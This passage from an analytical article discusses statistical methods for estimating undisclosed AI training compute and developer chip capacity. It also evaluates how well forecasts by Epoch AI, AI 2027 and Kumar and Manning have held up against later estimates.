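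To estimate *ρ* reliably, an analyst needs a variable that affects whether a developer publishes but not how much compute it uses. Copyright lawsuits might qualify, though the developers with the most compute may also attract the most lawsuits. Without such a variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality. With four or five models per developer, trying several values of *ρ* makes more sense than estimating one.

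Another method is to fill in each missing compute figure from the trend and then shift it by a stated amount. For example, if GPT-5's compute is set at the value on the trend line through OpenAI's five record-setting models, the growth rate stays at 3.8x a year. Setting it at half that value lowers the rate to 3.6x, at a third to 3.4x, and at a tenth to 3.0x.

This is easy to explain, and readers can choose the shift they find plausible. The data provide no information about the right shift, so the analyst should justify it with other evidence, such as Epoch AI's argument that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

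An analyst who doesn't want to choose a shift can calculate worst-case bounds, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. This requires only a lowest and a highest possible value for each missing figure. For GPT-5, the assumed minimum is 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute. Limits on training time, utilisation and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 imply a maximum of about 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The fitted growth rate is then between 2.7x and 5.2x a year.

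One additional fact can narrow such bounds considerably. For example, if GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, the upper bound falls from 5.2x to 3.7x. The full range is wider than these bounds because they exclude the ordinary uncertainty in the other five estimates. The bounds also widen quickly when more figures are missing. Google DeepMind has had no flagship with a compute estimate since early 2024, so worst-case bounds on its recent growth would be too wide to be useful.

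The last method deals with published figures that may be biased, rather than with missing ones. It gives each type of source its own bias term:

$$y_i = x_i + \beta_{s(i)} + e_i$$

In this equation, *xᵢ* is the true log value, *β* is the typical bias of source type *s*, and *eᵢ* is the remaining error. The source types might be listing documents, voluntary statements, competitors' estimates and press reports. An analyst could expect almost no bias in audited spending and a larger, more uncertain bias in a competitor's estimate.

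If all of a company's figures come from the same type of source, a constant bias cancels in the growth rate. This may help OpenAI's power series, but it doesn't help Anthropic's growth estimate for 2025, because its two capacity figures come from different types of source. Correcting for a possible overstatement in the spending-based figure for 2024 raises Anthropic's rate to about 7.5x. If the memo also understates Anthropic's 2025 power by 10%, the rate becomes 8.3x.

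Estimating a bias term requires two types of source for the same quantity, and such pairs are rare. Epoch AI's two estimates for OpenAI are one such pair. The spending method gives a much higher figure than the power method for 2024 but a slightly lower one for 2025. This change could be due to ordinary estimation error, but it does not support the assumption that a source type has the same bias every year. The memo is the only example of a competitor's estimate, and the size of its bias will remain a judgement until Anthropic publishes its own capacity in gigawatts.

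## How well have these estimates and forecasts held up?

In May 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3, the largest model at the beginning of the decade at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would give 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google unveiled Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, are both within these ranges.

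This is weak evidence. Epoch AI had fitted the growth rate to data up to May 2024, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the rate already reflected the models it was supposed to predict. The compute figures for these models are also estimates. If GPT-4's figure is accurate only to within a factor of 3, any growth rate from 3.0x to 6.7x would have passed.

Epoch AI also calculated growth rates from data that ended before GPT-3. Training compute had grown 3.2x a year across all notable models and 6.9x a year among the ten largest, so an analyst in 2020 might have chosen any rate from 3x to 7x. Extrapolating at those rates gives between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. The compute estimates for both models fall within these ranges, but the range for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of 20.

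The test also follows the largest model from any company. A fairer test for a single developer is to apply Epoch AI's 2024 growth rate for OpenAI, 5.3x a year, to a later model. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate gives 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That is 2.6 times Epoch AI's higher estimate for GPT-4.5 and almost 9 times its lower one. The 90% interval for the growth rate gives a range of 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which includes the higher estimate but not the lower.

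### Estimates of chips at the end of 2024

Estimates of a company's chips can look badly wrong when compared with figures that count different chips. In late 2024, outside estimates based on Nvidia's revenue and the buyers' capital spending put the chips Google owned at 1 million to 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI now estimates 1.36 million, close to the middle of that range. Its estimate for the chips Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2024 is 420,000, about a third as many.

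The late-2024 figure for Meta was 600,000 H100e, taken from the company's own forecast. Epoch AI now estimates 829,000, 1.4 times as many. It estimates that Nvidia chips alone account for 603,000, so almost all of the difference comes from AMD chips.

In April 2025, AI 2027 published estimates for all five developers in nearly the same unit as Epoch AI's. For Google and Meta, it estimated how many chips each company owned and assumed that about 30% of them were used for frontier AI.

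| Quantity at the end of 2024 | AI 2027 (H100e) | Epoch AI, 2026 (H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, chips owned | 1.8 million | 1.36 million | 1.3x too high |
| Meta, chips owned | 1.1 million | 829,000 | 1.3x too high |
| OpenAI, capacity used | 460,000 | 384,000 | 1.2x too high |
| Anthropic, capacity used | 360,000 | 209,000 | 1.7x too high |
| Google DeepMind, capacity used | 540,000 | 420,000 | 1.3x too high |
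| Meta's AI lab, capacity used | 330,000 | 248,000 | 1.3x too high |
| xAI, capacity used | 200,000 | 203,000 | Within 2% |

Most of these errors are smaller than Epoch AI's uncertainty about the labs. The exception is the estimate of 360,000 for Anthropic, which is above the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval (298,000). AI 2027 attributed much of Anthropic's capacity to a new Amazon cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips (about 260,000 H100e), but much of that cluster probably wasn't running until 2025.

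AI 2027 seems to have overestimated Google's and Meta's chips mainly because its figure for the world total was too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100e at roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million at the end of 2025. If the total tripled that year, as Epoch AI estimates, it was just under 7 million at the end of 2024, compared with AI 2027's 8.5 million. AI 2027 had the shares nearly right, giving Google 21% of the world's chips and Meta 13%, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 20% and 12%.

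The later figures are estimates too. Epoch AI's split of AMD's sales among buyers comes mainly from 2024 industry estimates. Its shares for DeepMind and Meta's lab are largely guesses, so the close agreement for those two labs is between two sets of guesses.

### AI 2027's forecasts for 2025

AI 2027 also forecast how much compute the leading developer would use and how many chips the large owners would add in 2025. The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's later figures. The OpenAI comparison uses yearly averages, which assume that capacity grew at a steady rate within each year.

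| Quantity | Forecast for 2025 (H100e) | Later estimate (H100e) | Forecast growth | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer (OpenAI), yearly average | 1.0 million | 0.9 million | 4.0x | 4.2x |
| Google, chips owned at year-end | 4.0 million | 5.0 million | 2.2x | 3.7x |
| Meta, chips owned at year-end | 2.7 million | 2.3 million | 2.5x | 2.8x |
| xAI, capacity at year-end | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | 7.5x | 3.1x |
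| World, chips produced or sold by year-end | 18 million | About 20 million | 2.1x | About 3x |

The forecast for OpenAI was very accurate. For the world as a whole, AI 2027 started from too high a level and underestimated growth by a third. These errors nearly cancelled, so its forecast of the level was off by only about 10%.

The world comparison also depends on whether it counts all chips sold or only those in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. AI 2027 calculated its 18 million by adding up production, so the number of chips sold is the better comparison.

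The largest error was in the forecast for xAI. AI 2027 based it on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, and assumed that xAI would carry out this plan in full and on time. Even if xAI had already bought the second batch of chips for Colossus 2, which came online by April 2026, its total would rise to about 0.9 million H100e, and the forecast would still be 1.6 times too high.

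AI 2027's forecasts for training runs are harder to judge. In its scenario, the leading developer finishes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger forecast assumes that the developer has 9% of the world's compute, or about 1.6 million H100e, and devotes 40% of that compute to training. OpenAI had a similar total capacity at the end of 2025, 1.74 million H100e.

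The 40% is much more doubtful. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $480 million, or 7%, went to the final training runs of models it released. Replacing 40% with 7% reduces the forecast from 4 × 10²⁷ to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. AI 2027 called its assumptions about how developers use compute a "best guess" and its capacity forecasts "uncertain but informed", and the capacity forecasts have so far been more accurate.

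### Forecasts of how many models would pass a threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed various amounts of training compute. They projected the total compute used for AI, assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and assumed that the largest run each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training total. They then divided the total among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

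In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected the largest training run from investment, the price of computing and training time, then drew the sizes of the year's other models from the historical distribution.

| Forecast | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| Epoch AI, by 2026 | – | About 10 |
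| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, already within the interval for the end of the year. But about 30 such models were known when Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April, so reaching the lower limit of 32 required only about two more. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, two were known and the lower limit was three.

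Epoch AI has published estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP for at least four models: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. That count is within Kumar and Manning's interval but less than half of Epoch AI's own forecast. However, Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and its lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Without those two models, the count would be two, which is below Kumar and Manning's interval.

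The two forecasts aren't fully independent of AI 2027 or of each other. In calculating their growth rate, Kumar and Manning gave three quarters of the weight to AI 2027's forecast of 3.4x a year and one quarter to the historical 6.3x in Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI used the same database for its forecast, so an error in the database's older compute estimates would affect both forecasts.

Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside their 90% intervals. They call this "considerable evidence" that the intervals will capture future counts. However, they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years, and four of the 24 counts were zeros where the method could only produce zero. Their result for 2024 is more informative because they didn't fit the method to that year. It gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, compared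 with 24 on Epoch AI's list, though they had set the size of the largest run to its known value.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test by withholding all data after a cutoff year and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models across four thresholds with a 2022 cutoff, and by 8.5 with a 2019 cutoff. The test used a simple extrapolation of training compute instead of the full method with investment and prices, so it doesn't show how well that method works.

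### Wrong forecasts and missing observations

If a forecast predicts ten models but only four estimates are published, developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, or outsiders may no longer be able to estimate the models' compute. Both forecasts are based on past models with compute estimates, so they implicitly assume that such estimates will remain about as common as before. In 2023, Epoch AI had estimates for 44 of 70 notable new models (63%).

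Suppose ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP would have had estimates at the old rate of disclosure, but each now has only a 50% chance of getting one. The expected number of estimates is then five, with a 38% chance of four or fewer. Halving the rate of disclosure would therefore explain the whole shortfall. Delays in adding models to Epoch AI's table of notable models could also explain part of it, since the latest entry dates from September 2025.

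GPT-5 probably did depart from the trend, because the evidence that OpenAI chose to train a smaller model doesn't depend on the missing figure.

The lack of a known successor to Grok 4 is more ambiguous. A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's trends still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year after its release, and gave growth as 5x a year. At that rate, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The five developers' combined capacity grew 4.2x in 2025, so they had enough chips for a run of that size. At least one of them has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4 whose compute outsiders can't estimate, but this can't be confirmed from public information.

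Google DeepMind's last flagship model with a training compute estimate came out in February 2024, so nobody can currently say whether a forecast of the company's training compute succeeded. Such forecasts should count as unresolved. Counting them as failures would make the methods look worse than they are, and dropping them would give more weight to forecasts about companies that still publish.

### A hold-out test for individual developers

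A fair way to test a developer-level model is to hide each developer's latest disclosure, fit the model to all earlier data and predict the hidden value. This is harder than Epoch AI's cross-validation. Even in that easier test, predictions from a single trend line were off by a factor of about 15 for Google DeepMind's models, compared with about 7 for the ten largest models in the field.

The table shows a small version of the test for three developers, using Epoch AI's current estimates. The separate fit is a line through the developer's earlier record-setting models. The common fit keeps the developer's average level but uses the growth rate of 5.4x a year from the three 2024 trends. The partially pooled fit combines the two growth rates, with a between-developer spread of 0.3 and an error of 0.42 orders of magnitude per model. The last column repeats the developer's previous record.

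| Hidden model | Estimate (FLOP) | Separate | Partially pooled | Common | No growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.0x too low | 1.1x too low | 1.5x too high | 5.5x too low |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.4x too high | 2.3x too high | 2.2x too high | 1.3x too low |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3x too high | 2.6x too low | 3.0x too low | 1.4x too low |
| Typical error (geometric mean) | | 2.5x | 1.9x | 2.1x | 2.2x |

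Partial pooling has the smallest typical error by a narrow margin, but the ranking depends on one uncertain figure, the estimate for GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's lower estimate, partial pooling drops to third place, and the typical errors become 1.4x for no growth, 2.3x for separate fits, 2.6x for partial pooling and 3.2x for the common rate.

The result for Grok 4 also favours forecasts that stay close to Grok 3, from which Epoch AI scaled up its estimate.

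The 90% prediction intervals contain the hidden estimate in all nine cases, leaving out the no-growth forecasts. They extend a factor of 9 to 23 either way for the separate fits, about 7 for partial pooling and about 6 for the common rate. A test that counted only hits would rate the three methods equally, so it should also penalise width. One standard measure is the interval score:

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l-y,\ y-u)$$

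Here *l* and *u* are the ends of the interval and *y* is the hidden value, all on a log scale, and *α* is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Lower scores are better. A miss adds 20 times its distance from the interval to the score, so a method can't improve its score just by narrowing its intervals. There were no misses here, though, so the common rate scores best because its intervals are the narrowest, and three cases are too few to tell whether they are too narrow.

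In a full test, the analyst would also use the database as it stood at the cutoff, since Epoch AI revises old estimates when new information appears. The analyst would fix the between-developer spread before looking at the hidden values and exclude any data from after the cutoff when calculating the group's growth rate. For most developers, the test isn't yet possible for capacity. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI cover only the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025 at most, and a separate fit needs at least two earlier dates to give a growth rate.

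OpenAI's capacity allows a simple test. If it had grown 3.7x in 2025, as it did in 2024, the company would have ended the year with 1.43 million H100e, about 18% below Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million.

Because disclosure can be selective, hiding published figures can't show how well a method predicts unpublished ones.

### What five developers can show about a 90% interval

A 90% interval should contain the true value nine times out of ten. With one hidden value for each of five developers, the number of intervals that contain the true value can only range from zero to five, and most of these results are compatible with very different levels of accuracy.

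| Intervals that contain the hidden value | If true coverage is 90% | If it is 70% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| Four | 33% | 36% | 16% |
| Three or fewer | 8% | 47% | 81% |

Even five hits out of five would only rule out true coverage below about 55%, at the 95% confidence level. It would take 14 hits in a row to show that coverage is above 80%. Bad results are somewhat more informative, since an accurate method has less than a 1% chance of missing three or more times out of five.

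These calculations assume that the five results are independent. In the extreme case where all five share the same error, an accurate method would have a 90% chance of five hits and a 10% chance of none, so the five developers would provide only one independent test.

An analyst can learn a little more by dividing each error by the forecast's stated standard deviation. With five independent errors, the ratio of the true spread to the stated one can be estimated to within about 0.7 to 2.1 times the observed ratio. That could expose intervals that are several times too narrow, but not ones that are too narrow by half.

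More years of data would help, as long as developers keep disclosing something every year. Analysts could also run the test on the other organisations in Epoch AI's database, including research groups from before 2020. That would give them dozens of hidden values, though from organisations that may have grown quite differently from today's five largest.
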